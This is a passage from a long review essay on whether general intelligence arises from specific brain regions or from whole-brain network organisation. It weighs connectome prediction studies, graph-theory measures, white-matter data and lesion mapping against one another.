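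They then looked for the source of the prediction by restricting the model to parts of the brain. The best single network gave a correlation of 0.33, lower than the whole brain's, and the best pair gave 0.37. No network was necessary, since the correlation stayed at or above 0.41 when any one was removed from the full model, and at or above 0.37 when any two were.

Anderson and Barbey cite this study in support of a global theory, but Dubois and colleagues thought their own results agreed well with P-FIT, because the most informative networks were the frontoparietal, cingulo-opercular, default mode and visual ones. Networks for hearing and movement carried very little information. Because the information was spread out but unevenly distributed, supporters of either theory can emphasise the part of the result that fits their view.

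### Five theories in one sample

Anderson and Barbey compared the theories directly. Healthy adults aged 18 to 44 in Illinois each had a ten-minute resting scan and took tests of reasoning, vocabulary and decision-making. For the lateral prefrontal theory, P-FIT and the multiple-demand account, the model could use only connections between the regions each theory names. For Network Neuroscience Theory, it could use any connection in the whole brain. For process overlap theory, it could use connections from anywhere in the brain, but only those that were stronger in people with higher g.

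They ran every model on a map of 200 regions and a map of 400, with a strict (1%) and a loose (5%) threshold for choosing connections. The table gives the correlation between predicted and actual g. An asterisk marks results that beat at least 95% of the runs with shuffled scores.

| Theory | 200 regions, strict | 200 regions, loose | 400 regions, strict | 400 regions, loose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
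| Lateral prefrontal cortex | 0.21* | −0.01 | 0.22 | 0.25* |
| P-FIT | 0.25* | 0.15 | 0.03 | 0.08 |
| Multiple-demand system | 0.25* | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.18 |
| Process overlap theory | 0.11* | −0.02 | −0.02 | 0.02 |
| Network Neuroscience Theory | 0.25* | 0.16* | 0.17 | 0.22* |

At their best, the models for four of the five theories reached the same correlation, 0.25, which accounts for about 6% of the variance and leaves a typical error of 14.5 IQ points. The whole-brain model was the most consistent. It averaged 0.20 over the four settings, compared with 0.17 for lateral prefrontal cortex, and produced the only result to survive the strictest correction for running 20 tests. But in the setting where it produced that result, the prefrontal model reached 0.25 with about 235 connections, while the whole-brain model reached 0.22 with more than 18,000.

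Anderson and Barbey also claim that the whole-brain model's errors were reliably smaller than those of every rival. On the coarser map with the strict threshold, its average error was 0.72 on the scale of g, and the multiple-demand model's was 0.73. They resampled their participants 1,000 times and compared the models in each sample. The whole-brain model's advantage over the multiple-demand model averaged 0.042, with a standard deviation of 0.033, so a rough 95% range runs from −0.02 to 0.11 and includes zero. The range for its advantage over P-FIT also includes zero. The interval they published for the multiple-demand comparison, 0.039 to 0.046, is far narrower. It seems to show how precisely the 1,000 resamples estimate the average advantage, rather than how much the advantage would vary in new groups of people, so drawing more resamples would narrow it even without more participants.

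Anderson and Barbey's test of process overlap theory was hardly fair. Kovacs and Conway place the shared executive processes mainly in prefrontal and parietal cortex, and their theory doesn't imply that connections all over the brain should be stronger in people with higher g. Anderson and Barbey expected overlap between networks to appear as stronger connections, but two cognitive tests can draw on the same process without any connection being stronger.

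Their evidence for weak ties has a related problem. They built one model from connections that are stronger in high scorers and another from connections that are weaker in high scorers, which they called weak connections. The second model did slightly better, with a correlation of 0.15 compared with 0.11. But a connection that is weaker in high scorers can still be among the strongest in everyone's brain. To test Barbey's claim, researchers would have to choose connections by how strong they are and how far they reach, and see whether those predict g.

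The models were also no better at predicting the tests most closely related to g. The whole-brain model predicted resistance to sunk costs (not continuing with something just because of what has already been spent on it), one of the tests least related to g, with a correlation of 0.27. For logical reasoning, the test most closely related to g, the correlation was 0.16. Anderson and Barbey take this as a sign that brain organisation matters for narrow abilities as well as general ones. With correlations this small, it could also mean that the models picked up something other than g.

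### More connections, or better ones

A whole-brain model's larger choice of connections can help it even if the extra ones are no better. Suppose that a single property of the brain correlates with g at 0.5, and that each connection reflects this property so noisily that it correlates with g at only 0.1. If the noise in each connection is independent, the average of n connections correlates with g at

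0.5 / √(1 + 24/n).

For 24 connections this gives 0.35, and for 240 it gives 0.48. The larger set wins because more of the noise cancels out.

Anderson and Barbey anticipated the objection that the whole-brain model's size alone explains their result. When they added scrambled connections to a model, its accuracy did not improve, and when they loosened the threshold to let in more real connections, accuracy mostly fell. These checks show that more inputs don't automatically help. But scrambled connections contain no signal to average, and a looser threshold lets in worse connections, so neither check tests the regional theories with as many good connections as the whole-brain model had.

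They also argue, with some justification, that the whole-brain model faced the harder test. On the coarser map, it had 16,974 more candidate connections than the multiple-demand model, so about 170 more useless ones should have been selected by chance. It still tied with the smaller model, which suggests that connections outside the multiple-demand system carry some information about g. But the whole-brain model also included all the multiple-demand connections, and adding the rest of the brain did not raise the correlation.

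The results also depend on which connections count as part of a region. The regional models could use only connections between the regions a theory names, yet Duncan and Cole both think that frontal regions matter because of their influence on the rest of the brain. Cole found that one lateral prefrontal region's connections to the whole brain predict intelligence, according to Health Imaging's *fMRI scans of global brain connectivity can predict intelligence*. On a map of 200 regions, one such hub has 199 connections, which reach every network. Even if only those connections mattered, they would be spread over the whole brain, and a model restricted to connections within the frontal lobes would miss most of them.

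Anderson and Barbey reply that too many connections passed the threshold for all of them to involve the regions named by the other theories. Their own counts don't support this for the multiple-demand system. On the coarser map, 1,253 of the connections that passed don't join two of the system's 77 regions. But 9,471 connections link those regions to the other 123, so all 1,253 could still involve one of the system's regions. About 13% of the connections within the system passed the threshold, compared with 7% of all other connections.

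Thiele, Faskowitz and colleagues (2024), in *Choosing explanation over performance*, controlled for size much more carefully. They used data from 806 adults in the Human Connectome Project, scanned at rest and during seven tasks, and registered their plans in advance. Their models were small neural networks, which can detect nonlinear relationships. They divided the cortex into 100 regions, which gives 4,950 connections, and identified the regions proposed in P-FIT, the multiple-demand account and the lateral prefrontal theory. They compared each theory's model with 100 others built on the same number of randomly chosen cortical regions, and so the same number of connections.

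In several conditions, the theories' regions predicted g significantly better than random regions did, so the number of connections alone does not explain their accuracy. The most accurate of the theories' models used a version of the multiple-demand system with 26 regions. All of the theories' models did worse than the whole-brain model, which reached an average correlation of 0.31, but that model also used more connections than the 325 among those 26 regions.

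The best evidence for the whole-brain side comes from another comparison. Thiele and colleagues compared the connections among a few regions with the same number of connections drawn at random from the whole brain. Ten regions, for example, have 45 connections among them, while 45 random connections can involve as many as 90 regions. The comparison covered several set sizes, and the scattered connections predicted g better. Spreading the inputs over the brain therefore improves prediction even when their number stays the same. This doesn't show that intelligence itself depends on that spread. Connections that share a region also share some of its measurement noise, so scattered connections may predict better because they provide more independent information, just as a pollster learns more from 45 households than from 45 members of ten families.

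### When every network is dispensable

The formula for averaging connections also explains how each network could be dispensable for prediction. If 240 connections all reflect the same property, deleting any 24 of them lowers the correlation only from 0.48 to 0.47. The property could still originate in one place, just as an infection in a single tooth can cause a fever that doctors can measure in the mouth, the ear or the armpit.

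Thiele and colleagues found this sort of redundancy. Removing any one network from the model's inputs did not significantly reduce accuracy. In most conditions, accuracy also did not fall significantly when the model used only one network's connections, including its links to the rest of the brain, as long as that network was the default mode, the frontoparietal or one of the two attention networks. If the first result counts against a seat of intelligence in the frontoparietal network, the second should count in favour of one there, and equally in favour of one in the default mode network. Deleting inputs from a model shows which information can be replaced, which is not enough to establish whether either network is a seat of intelligence.

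Thiele and colleagues also searched for the most useful connections. The best 1,000 predicted g as well as all 4,950 did, and they involved all 100 regions. But the best 1,000 in one task overlapped with the best 1,000 in another by only 19% to 27%. If these figures give the share of one set that also appears in the other, two sets drawn at random would overlap by about 20%. Either different tasks reveal g through quite different connections, or so many connections carry similar information that the choice among them is partly arbitrary.

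They reply that redundancy may be part of what makes people intelligent. A person who can solve a problem in several ways might use different pathways for each. They also cite evidence that spare pathways protect people's abilities in old age. This is possible, but it requires that another network could do the work if one failed. The models show only that different networks' activity carries the same information about a person's score. That would also happen if one frontal hub influenced activity everywhere, even if no other network could do the hub's work.

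Dubois and colleagues recognised this limit in their own deletions. Damage to a brain region also disturbs the regions that depend on it, but deleting the region from a dataset leaves its effects on the rest of the brain in the remaining data, where the model can still use them. None of these prediction studies controlled for that, and Barbey's 2026 finding that removing single networks made little difference is open to the same objection.

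### Information without influence

Cross-validation can't distinguish causes from mere correlates, because a misleading signal in the people used to build a model will usually also be present in the people used to test it. In April 2013 the Human Connectome Project changed the software that turns raw scanner data into images, which left a trace in the scans. Dubois and colleagues found that people scanned before the change had, by chance, slightly lower g on average. A model could have used the trace to predict g more accurately, so they removed this effect, along with those of age, sex and head movement.

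Head movement is a more common problem. People with lower scores tend to move more in the scanner, and movement changes the apparent strength of connections throughout the brain. A model that relied on these changes would look like a whole-brain model of intelligence. All the teams corrected for movement, though Dubois and colleagues admit that the usual correction probably doesn't remove every effect. Thiele and colleagues also found that their 1,000 best connections were no more closely related to movement, age or sex than connections chosen at random. Adjusting for household income barely changed the pattern of accuracy across networks and tasks. These checks make the simplest artefacts unlikely explanations, but they can't rule out the effects of factors the researchers didn't measure.

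Connectivity can also be an effect of intelligence. People can think about anything during a resting scan, and those with higher g may think more complicated thoughts. Their connectivity would then predict their scores because it reflects what they were thinking during the scan.

Predicting g from a measure based on a specific idea about how the brain works can bring us closer to a mechanism. In *Structural-functional brain network coupling during cognitive demand reveals intelligence-relevant communication strategies*, Popp, Thiele and colleagues (2025) measured how closely functional connectivity follows the underlying white matter. They used data from 764 adults in the Human Connectome Project and set aside 232 for a later check. For each of 358 regions, they calculated how strongly it should interact with the others if signals took the shortest route through the white matter, if they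 spread along all routes at once, or if their success depended on how easily a random walk would find the shortest route. They also tried the simpler assumption that regions with similar wiring behave alike. In each case, a region's coupling is the correlation between its predicted pattern of interactions and its actual functional connectivity.

Because the best rule might differ between regions, the model used for each region the measures of coupling most closely related to g, as determined only from the people on whom it was built. Its predictions correlated with g at 0.18 for resting scans, 0.25 for a working memory task and 0.27 (7% of the variance) for all seven tasks combined. The prediction from a movement task was not significant. An artefact of the scanner should affect every task, so better prediction from the memory task suggests that at least part of the signal is related to thinking.

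Popp and colleagues connect their results with the view of intelligence as a whole-brain phenomenon. But when they averaged coupling over the whole brain, it was related to g in only one of the eight conditions, a task of matching faces and shapes, and this result did not replicate in the held-out participants. The pattern of which regions had high or low coupling under which rule did predict g. PsyPost's report on global efficiency similarly distinguishes a distributed pattern of local connectivity from a property of the brain as a whole. Barbey's theory requires such a whole-brain property, but a model that assigns a separate measure to each region can predict intelligence from the local pattern alone.

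The combined model also predicted g in the 232 people set aside, with a correlation of 0.20. In two smaller Dutch samples, of 126 and 180 people, models built from scratch did not predict test scores significantly. Some single-task models carried over from the American data did, but the correlations were at most 0.15 in one sample and 0.05 in the other. Popp and colleagues suggest that the small samples and the different scanners and tasks may explain the weak results. Unlike Thiele and colleagues, they did not compare their whole-brain model with models of equal size built on a few regions, so their results can't show whether the prediction needed the whole brain.

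## Whether whole-brain measures track intelligence

The prediction studies combined hundreds or thousands of measurements from each brain, so their models could succeed by adding up many separate local effects. A more direct test of a whole-brain theory is to describe each brain by a single number and check whether people with higher numbers have higher g. Researchers have done this with brain size, the efficiency and clustering of the brain's connections, and how much its connectivity changes over time.

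### Brain volume

The simplest whole-brain measure is total brain volume, which correlates with g at about 0.3. People whose brains are one standard deviation larger than average therefore have IQs about 4.5 points above average (0.3 × 15), on average. Of two randomly chosen people, the one with the larger brain has the higher IQ about 60% of the time. Brain volume is a poor guide to any individual's intelligence, but few brain measures predict it better.

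The correlation between brain volume and g does not support Network Neuroscience Theory, even though volume is a whole-brain measure. Volume would stay the same if the connections joined different regions. A larger brain might help because it has more nerve cells, more long connections, or for some other reason, and the correlation can't distinguish between these explanations.

Brain volume still matters for testing the theory, because it affects many network measures. A measure of organisation could correlate with g only because it correlates with volume, so researchers have to check how much of the correlation remains after they control for volume.

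### Why the early studies misled

The claim that intelligent people have efficient brain networks was first based on very small samples. Metzen, Stammen and colleagues (2024) review this work in *Investigating robust associations between functional connectivity based on graph theory and general intelligence*. In one of the first studies, van den Heuvel and colleagues scanned 19 people at rest and found that those with higher IQs had shorter average paths in their functional networks. Pamplona and colleagues found no such relationship in 29 people, and neither did Hilger and colleagues in 54.

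With 19 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.46 to be statistically significant. If the true correlation between efficiency and g is 0.1, a study of this size has only about a 6% chance of finding a significant positive correlation, and any it finds will be at least four and a half times the true value. It also has about a 1% chance of finding a significant negative correlation. If journals prefer significant results, readers will mainly see exaggerated correlations.

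Researchers need about 780 people for an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.1, but only about 85 for a correlation of 0.3, which is roughly the correlation between brain volume and intelligence. This helps explain why the result for brain volume has held up better than most.

Studies of single connections need far larger samples, because the correlations are smaller and researchers test so many of them. The map that Buchanan and colleagues used has 818 connections, so a researcher might divide the usual significance threshold by 818 to limit false positives. A study would then need more than 9,000 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.05 at any one connection.

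Kruschwitz and colleagues tested whether network efficiency was related to intelligence in a much larger sample of 1,096 people from the Human Connectome Project. They defined the network in several ways, with between 100 and 21,637 nodes. Path length, global efficiency and clustering showed no significant relationship with overall cognitive scores under any definition.

### One analysis in four samples

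Peculiarities of the participants or scanner can still mislead a single large study. Metzen and colleagues therefore applied the same network analysis to four samples: adults from Bochum in Germany, adults from Minnesota, participants in the Human Connectome Project, and people aged 6 to 85 from the Rockland area of New York. They calculated g separately in each sample and divided the brain into 376 regions, including 16 beneath the cortex. Before correlating the network measures with g, they removed the effects of age, sex, handedness, brain volume and head movement.

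They measured small-world organisation in a way that avoids a weakness of the usual ratio, in which high clustering can make up for long paths. Small-world propensity is

1 − √[(ΔC² + ΔL²) / 2].

Here ΔC is how far the network's clustering falls below that of a regular lattice, as a fraction of the difference in clustering between a lattice and a random network. ΔL is how far its average path length exceeds that of a random network, as a fraction of the difference in path length between a lattice and a random network. A network needs both high clustering and short paths to have a high propensity. The ring of 100 nodes is a lattice, so its ΔC is 0 and its ΔL is 1, which gives a propensity of 0.29. A random network has a ΔC of 1 and a ΔL of 0, which also gives 0.29. The rerouted ring, with clustering of 0.43 and an average path of 6 edges, has a propensity of 0.78.

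The table gives each measure's correlation with g. The Human Connectome Project values come from all four resting scans together, and the Rockland values come from the scan with the fastest imaging. An asterisk marks the table's only significant result.

| Sample | People | Global efficiency | Clustering | Small-world propensity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human Connectome Project | 1,007 | −0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
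| Bochum | 557 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Rockland | 385 | −0.05 | 0.11* | −0.01 |
| Minnesota | 274 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.08 |

The correlations with g, weighted by sample size, average about zero for efficiency, 0.02 for small-world propensity and 0.05 for clustering. The clustering result might be real, but it would account for about 0.2% of the variance in g. It was also inconsistent between scans in the Human Connectome Project, where clustering correlated significantly with g in the first scan on the first day (0.07) but not in the second scan that day (0.03).

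Metzen and colleagues suggest that unreliable measurement may have hidden a relationship between whole-brain measures and g. A measure that ranks people differently from one day to the next can't correlate strongly with something as stable as g. When they compared the two days of scanning in the Human Connectome Project, they found reliabilities of 0.47 for global efficiency, 0.41 for small-world propensity and 0.30 for clustering, where 1 means perfect agreement.

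This explanation works only for small effects. Random error multiplies a correlation by the square root of the reliability, so a true correlation of 0.3 between efficiency and g would appear as 0.3 × √0.47, or about 0.21. A sample of 1,000 people is large enough to detect correlations of about 0.06, so it would almost certainly detect this one. A true correlation of 0.1 would appear as about 0.07, which the same sample would miss nearly half the time. The study therefore makes it very unlikely that resting efficiency matters as much as brain size, but it doesn't rule out a slight effect.

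The procedure used to remove doubtful connections may also have made differences in efficiency harder to find. For each person, it kept the set of connections with the best trade-off between global efficiency and total connection strength, which could make people look more alike in efficiency. But this is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Kruschwitz and colleagues used a different procedure and also found no link between efficiency and intelligence.

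### When regional measures work and global ones fail

The largest test of functional networks also found no robust link between whole-brain measures and intelligence, but it did find one for regional measures. *Regional, But Not Brain-Wide, Graph Theoretic Metrics Are Robustly and Reproducibly Linked* (Molloy, Taxali and colleagues, 2025) reports early results from resting brain scans of 5,937 children in a large American study of adolescent brain development, and repeats the analysis in 847 adults from the Human Connectome Project. PsyPost describes the full version, published in *Cerebral Cortex*.

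Molloy and colleagues calculated nine measures of the whole network, including global efficiency and small-worldness. None had a meaningful relationship with general ability, and a model that combined all nine did hardly any better. They also calculated sixteen measures that give each region its own value, and fifteen of these predicted ability in the children. The best predictor was within-module degree, which is how strongly a region connects to the other regions in its module. The adults showed largely the same pattern.

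Global network measures overlap, so the nine failures are not independent pieces of evidence. Madole, Buchanan and colleagues (2023) studied this overlap among eleven common measures in the white-matter networks of 8,185 people. *Relative Strength Variability Measures for Brain Structural Connectomes and Their Relationship With Cognitive Functioning* cites their work as evidence that many of these measures correlate highly. If the same is true of functional networks, the nine measures Molloy and colleagues tested capture only a few distinct whole-brain properties.

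Regional values can predict g even when whole-brain values can't, because global efficiency is the average of the efficiencies of all the regions, and averaging discards the differences between them. Suppose that twenty regions vary independently, and that some measure correlates with g at 0.1 in ten of them and at −0.1 in the other ten. The average over all twenty has a correlation of zero with g, but adding the first ten and subtracting the other ten gives a score that correlates with g at 0.45. If the measure had correlated at 0.1 in all twenty, the plain average would also have correlated with g at 0.45.

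The relationship between within-module degree and ability varies by brain region. According to PsyPost, higher ability was associated with higher values in the cerebellum and the temporal poles, at the front ends of the temporal lobes, but with lower values in the striatum, a group of structures deep in the brain, and in other parts of the temporal cortex. Uniformly higher values across the brain would therefore not match the pattern associated with higher ability.

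Intelligence can therefore be spread over many regions without being a property of the whole network, and the success of the regional measures is evidence only that it is spread out. That success doesn't show that regions support intelligence in isolation, however, because a region's within-module degree depends on its connections to other regions and on how researchers divide the whole network into modules.

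The comparison between global and regional measures was also uneven, because a global measure gives one number per person and a regional measure gives hundreds, so the regional models had much more information. The whole-brain theory doesn't necessarily require global measures to outperform regional ones, but it does require global organisation to be related to g, and Molloy and colleagues found almost no relationship.

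Even the regional measures kept only 36% to 39% of the predictive power of a model that used all of the more than 87,000 connections. Which regions a region connects to seems to matter more than how many strong connections it has. *The neural basis of intelligence in fine-grained cortical topographies* provides similar evidence. It matched small-scale connectivity patterns across people's brains before predicting g, and the fine patterns within regions accounted for about twice as much of the variance in g as coarse ones did.

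Metzen and colleagues had less success with single regions. They used a method that drops most regions from the model and keeps those most useful for predicting g, and it kept no region in all four samples. Even for separate scans of the same people, the selected regions overlapped by at most 7%. As in the prediction studies, the choice among regions that provide similar information may be partly arbitrary, so the overall pattern could still be real. The efficiency of eight regions selected in the Human Connectome Project accounted for 9% of the variance in g in the Minnesota sample, but failed to predict g in the other two samples. In a group the size of the Minnesota sample, eight measures unrelated to g would be expected to account for about 3%.

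Metzen and colleagues did not test within-module degree, though they recommend it for future work. They cite evidence that frontal and parietal regions are better connected in more intelligent people, both within their own modules and to other modules. *Intelligence is associated with the modular structure of intrinsic brain networks* had already tested for such links, partly because performance on memory tasks closely related to g seemed to depend on how the brain divides into modules.

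More connection between brain networks doesn't always go with higher test scores. *Intrinsic brain mapping of cognitive abilities* analysed three groups of people who had taken different batteries of tests. Across the batteries, greater integration of the default mode network and limbic regions, which are involved in emotion and memory, was associated with lower scores. A single measure of whole-brain integration would combine this negative relationship with positive ones.

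### White matter and the effect of size

Whole-brain measures track intelligence better in white matter. Buchanan and colleagues analysed 20,182 people from their three cohorts and held back another 18,642 from the UK Biobank to check the results. They calculated average connection strength, global efficiency and clustering for three networks per person, based respectively on streamline counts, anisotropy and diffusivity. They adjusted the effects on g for age, sex and scanner and reported them on the same scale as a correlation. The median effect was 0.18 for the streamline networks, 0.13 for anisotropy and −0.08 for diffusivity, which is lower in healthier tissue.

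These results fit the easier case in the twenty-region example. More streamlines and higher anisotropy were associated with higher g in most regions, so averaging over the brain strengthened the signal. Effects were significant in 85% of the 85 regions for streamline counts, 73% for anisotropy and 82% for diffusivity. These regions lay in every lobe and beneath the cortex. Between 40% and 53% of the 818 individual connections had significant effects for each measure, but only 94 had them for all three.

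Brain size could explain much of the streamline result. The streamline count correlates at 0.80 with brain volume, and volume correlates at about 0.3 with g. If streamlines were related to g only because larger brains have more of them, they would correlate with g at about 0.80 × 0.3 = 0.24, which is more than the 0.18 observed. When Buchanan and colleagues corrected the counts for the volume of the regions that the streamlines connect, the average effect across regions fell from 0.10 to 0.03. They made this comparison for the regional values, so it doesn't show how far the global effect of 0.18 would fall.

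They think part of the drop may be a real effect that correcting for brain size removed, because larger brains may support better thinking precisely by having more long connections. This is reasonable, but a diffusion scan can't show whether they're right, since software may find more streamlines in a larger brain simply because there is more tissue to sample.

Anisotropy and diffusivity avoid this problem, since neither correlates with brain volume at more than 0.10. Their relationships with g suggest that the condition of white matter matters across the brain, regardless of brain size, but they don't show whether the arrangement of connections matters. If two brains had the same layout but every connection was twice as strong in one, its global efficiency, as researchers usually calculate it for such networks, would also be twice as high. The efficiency results therefore can't show that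 layout matters unless efficiency helps predict g after accounting for average connection strength.

In the UK Biobank, the pattern of connections again predicted g better than any of the global measures did. Buchanan and colleagues gave each of the 818 connections a weight based on its effect in the main analysis, then used the weighted total to predict g in the people they had held back. The predictions correlated with g at 0.26 for streamline counts, about 0.18 for diffusivity and somewhat less for anisotropy. None of these correlations exceeds the usual one for brain volume, although the UK Biobank's short, unsupervised tests probably lowered them.

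Buchanan and colleagues also emphasise long connections within a hemisphere, but their evidence supports Barbey's idea about long, weak ties less than it first seems to. Among the significant connections, those within a hemisphere outnumbered those between hemispheres by more than four to one. The ratio on the whole map is 3.9 to one (647 connections within a hemisphere and 166 between the two), so a random selection would have looked much the same. Connections between lobes likewise outnumber those within lobes on the whole map, by 558 to 230.

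Most of the participants were over 45, and ageing may partly explain why these effects are so widespread. In the UK Biobank, the relationship between diffusivity and g grew stronger with age in 71 of the 85 regions, especially frontal ones. If some people's white matter deteriorates throughout the brain while their thinking slows, g will correlate with white matter everywhere, but that decline would not explain why the same people differed in intelligence when they were 20.

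### Different answers from the same volunteers

Barbey's group at Notre Dame reported in 2026 that the brains of people with higher g were more small-world, while Molloy and colleagues found no meaningful relationship between the two. The studies used 831 and 847 adults from the Human Connectome Project. Since the project enrolled about 1,200 people, more than 450 must have been in both analyses. Differences between the participants are therefore unlikely to explain much of the disagreement.

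Molloy and colleagues, however, used only functional connectivity, which can be strong between two regions even when no white matter runs directly between them. Barbey's group combined functional connectivity with white-matter pathways. A path through their network follows routes that nerve fibres could take, so "short path" is a more literal description. Buchanan and colleagues also found global effects in white-matter networks where functional networks had shown none, so the type of network seems to matter.

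Using white matter also makes brain size a more serious concern. If the combined map retained any trace of size, that alone could make small-worldness correlate with g. In functional networks, some connections are negative, meaning that one region's activity falls as the other's rises, and measures such as path length have no obvious meaning for them. Metzen and colleagues set negative connections to zero, while Molloy and colleagues examined both positive and negative ones.

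The teams may also have drawn different conclusions from effects of similar size. In a sample of 831, a correlation of 0.07 is statistically significant but accounts for only 0.5% of the variance. A team could accurately report it as support for a prediction or call it negligible, but the effect would have to be larger for small-worldness to be an important part of the explanation of g.

For functional networks at rest, the negative result is much better supported. Several teams have found it, using different ways of building the network, in thousands of people outside the Human Connectome Project. The positive result needs a test of the combined network in another large sample, controlling for brain volume and average connection strength. Barbey's second sample of 145 adults is too small for this, with only about a one in five chance of detecting a correlation of 0.1.

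Molloy's study shows that the most popular measures of global organisation are poor evidence for the theory that intelligence is a global property of the brain. PsyPost goes too far in presenting the findings as evidence against the theory, since the people scanned were at rest, and global organisation might matter more when people work on a hard problem.

### Stability and the claim of flexibility

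In Barbey's theory, g depends above all on flexibility, which an average over a whole scan can't capture. Modal and average controllability were meant to capture it, but in the 2026 test by Ng and colleagues they did no better than plain connection strength. When averaged over participants, strength had an absolute correlation above 0.9 with both kinds of controllability across the resting patterns, though the correlation was weaker for differences between people in any one region.

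Ng and colleagues also checked which regions contributed most to the prediction. If modal controllability supports fluid intelligence, these should be the regions where it is highest. But in the white-matter network and two of the resting patterns, regions where it was low contributed more. In the most common resting pattern, the regions whose controllability predicted g overlapped more than expected by chance with the multiple-demand system, a set of control regions, even though the measure was designed for a whole-brain theory.

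These measures describe what a network could do, but researchers can also track how connectivity changes during a scan. In 2024, Ng and colleagues compared the timing of activity in every pair of regions for almost every image in the scan. Two regions whose activity rose and fell together scored 1, and two whose activity moved in opposite directions scored −1. They sorted the resulting patterns into six recurring states and calculated 91 measures of how each person's brain moved among them. Then they looked for combinations of these measures that correlated with combinations of scores on ten cognitive tests.

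The first combination involved nearly all the tests, much like g. People who scored higher stayed longer in two of the states, and their connectivity changed less within those states. It also changed less when they moved between similar states and more when they moved between very different ones. Their patterns were closer to the group average. The overall correlation was modest, at 0.18 in the full sample and 0.12 in people left out of the analysis.

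People who did better on a test of processing speed tended to switch between brain states more often, whereas people with higher g tended to have steadier brain activity. The link between switching and speed came from a second combination of measures, dominated by the speed test, with a correlation of 0.13 in held-out participants.

Other studies also link g to stability. Metzen and colleagues describe a study by Hilger and colleagues in which the brain's division into modules varied less over time in highly intelligent people, while the average degree of division was unrelated to intelligence. Ng and colleagues (2024) cite several comparisons of rest with tasks, in which connectivity changed less between the two in people with higher g.

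These findings can be reconciled with Network Neuroscience Theory, because a brain whose resting arrangement is already close to what most tasks require would need only small adjustments. Ng and colleagues interpret their results as a sign of efficient reconfiguration. But if both large and small changes count as flexibility, no result could contradict the theory. To make it testable, its defenders would have to specify in advance which changes should be large and which should be small for a given task.

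Scan noise may also explain these results. Noise blurs the recurring patterns, which makes connectivity appear to vary more within a state, reduces the contrast between states, and makes a person's patterns look less like the group average. People with noisier scans would therefore look like the lower scorers in the 2024 study. Metzen and colleagues found that people with lower g moved more in the scanner in some of their samples, with correlations between −0.09 and −0.29. Ng and colleagues excluded people who moved a lot and corrected for the remaining movement, but drowsiness or an imperfect correction could still leave a difference in noise. If the finding reflects how brains work, it should hold among people whose scans are equally clean, and the same people should show small changes between familiar tasks and larger changes when a problem is new.

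## What brain damage shows

Brain damage is better evidence about causes than scans of healthy people, because a region can be active during a task without being needed for it. *Graph lesion-deficit mapping of fluid intelligence* (Cipolotti, Ruffle and colleagues, 2022) gives language as an example. Imaging often shows activity on both sides of the brain when people use language, but language loss results mostly from damage to the left side.

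### Lashley's rats

Early experimental support for a whole-brain view came from Karl Lashley, an American psychologist who destroyed different amounts of rats' cortex in different places and counted their errors as they learned mazes. In *Brain Mechanisms and Intelligence* (1929), he reported that rats with more cortex missing made more errors, especially in difficult mazes, an effect he called "mass action". He also reported that it made little difference which part was missing, and called this interchangeability "equipotentiality". He didn't claim this for every ability, and accepted that rats need their visual cortex to tell patterns apart.

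Godfrey Thomson's theory that each mental test draws on many independent processes predicts much the same result. If these processes are scattered over the cortex and every test samples them at random, destroying a tenth of the cortex should remove about a tenth of the processes each test uses, wherever the damage is.

The psychologist Walter Hunter objected that running a maze draws on several abilities, since a rat can find its way by sight, smell, touch and the feel of its own movements. A small lesion might remove one of these and leave the others to make up for it, while a large lesion removes several. Larger lesions would then do more harm even if each area had a separate function. Lashley answered by removing the visual cortex of rats that were already blind, which made them worse at the maze. This is good evidence that the visual cortex is involved in more than vision, but it doesn't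 show that all areas do the same work. Large lesions were also more likely to reach structures beneath the cortex that rats need for learning routes, such as the hippocampus.

In people, the amount of damage seems to matter less than it did in Lashley's rats. *A right frontal network for analogical and deductive reasoning* (Mole, Ruffle and colleagues, 2025) studied 247 patients with damage on one side of the brain and found no significant correlation between the volume of the damage and scores on any of three reasoning tests. Lashley sometimes removed more than half of a rat's cortex, so mass action might still hold for losses far larger than most patients suffer. For ordinary strokes and tumours, though, location clearly matters more than Lashley's or Thomson's theories would suggest.

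### Matching a loss to a place

Researchers now look for critical locations by lesion mapping. They trace each patient's damage on a scan, fit the scan to a standard brain, and divide that brain into small cubes called voxels. For each voxel, they compare the scores of patients with damage there to the scores of patients without it. Barbey, Colom and colleagues (2012), in *An integrative architecture for general intelligence and executive function*, tested only voxels where at least four patients had damage, so their map shows no results for the rest.

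Testing so many voxels, like testing thousands of connections, produces false positives by chance. Barbey and colleagues limited the expected share of false positives among the voxels they reported to 5%. Sozer, Griffis and colleagues (2026) used a stricter method in *Cognition disconnected*. They shuffled the scores among the patients, mapped them again, and recorded the strongest result anywhere in the brain. They did this 1,000 times and kept a result from the unshuffled scores only if it was stronger than 95% of these maximums.

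Lesion size can also distort the map. If patients with large lesions do worse, any voxel that large lesions tend to include will look important. Many researchers therefore subtract the part of each score that lesion volume predicts. This makes the map more accurate, but it also removes the effect Lashley described. So even if a corrected map shows that location matters for a given amount of damage, the amount may still matter too.

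A harder problem is that strokes often damage neighbouring areas together, because a blocked artery cuts off blood to all the tissue it supplies. Suppose that one artery supplies neighbouring areas A and B, and that damage to A lowers a patient's score by 10 points while damage to B has no effect. Of 100 stroke patients, 20 have damage to A and 20 have damage to B, including 16 with damage to both. The patients with damage to B have lost 8 points on average (16 × 10 / 20), and the other 80 have lost half a point (4 × 10 / 80). Damage to B therefore seems to lower scores by 7.5 points, and in a noisy sample B could easily look like the critical area.

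Cipolotti and colleagues tried to separate the two effects by treating the brain as a network of voxels. They gave each link between two voxels one value for how often lesions damaged both and another for how badly those patients did on the test. They then used a statistical model to look for groups of voxels while keeping the two values separate. When they simulated deficits at known locations, the model identified those locations better than the usual voxel-by-voxel comparison did.

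### The general factor and the left hemisphere

Gläscher, Rudrauf and colleagues computed g from a range of tests in 241 patients (*Distributed neural system for general intelligence revealed by lesion mapping*, 2010). Low g was associated with damage to a limited set of frontal and parietal areas, including the front tip of the frontal lobes, and to the white matter connecting them. Ralph Adolphs, one of the researchers, said in a Caltech statement that g could have depended only on how the whole brain functions, but that they hadn't found this. He thought the result fitted P-FIT well.

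Adolphs later worked with Dubois on the study that predicted g from connections all over the brain. The two findings are compatible, because activity in many regions may reflect a person's intelligence even if only a few of those regions lower it when damaged.

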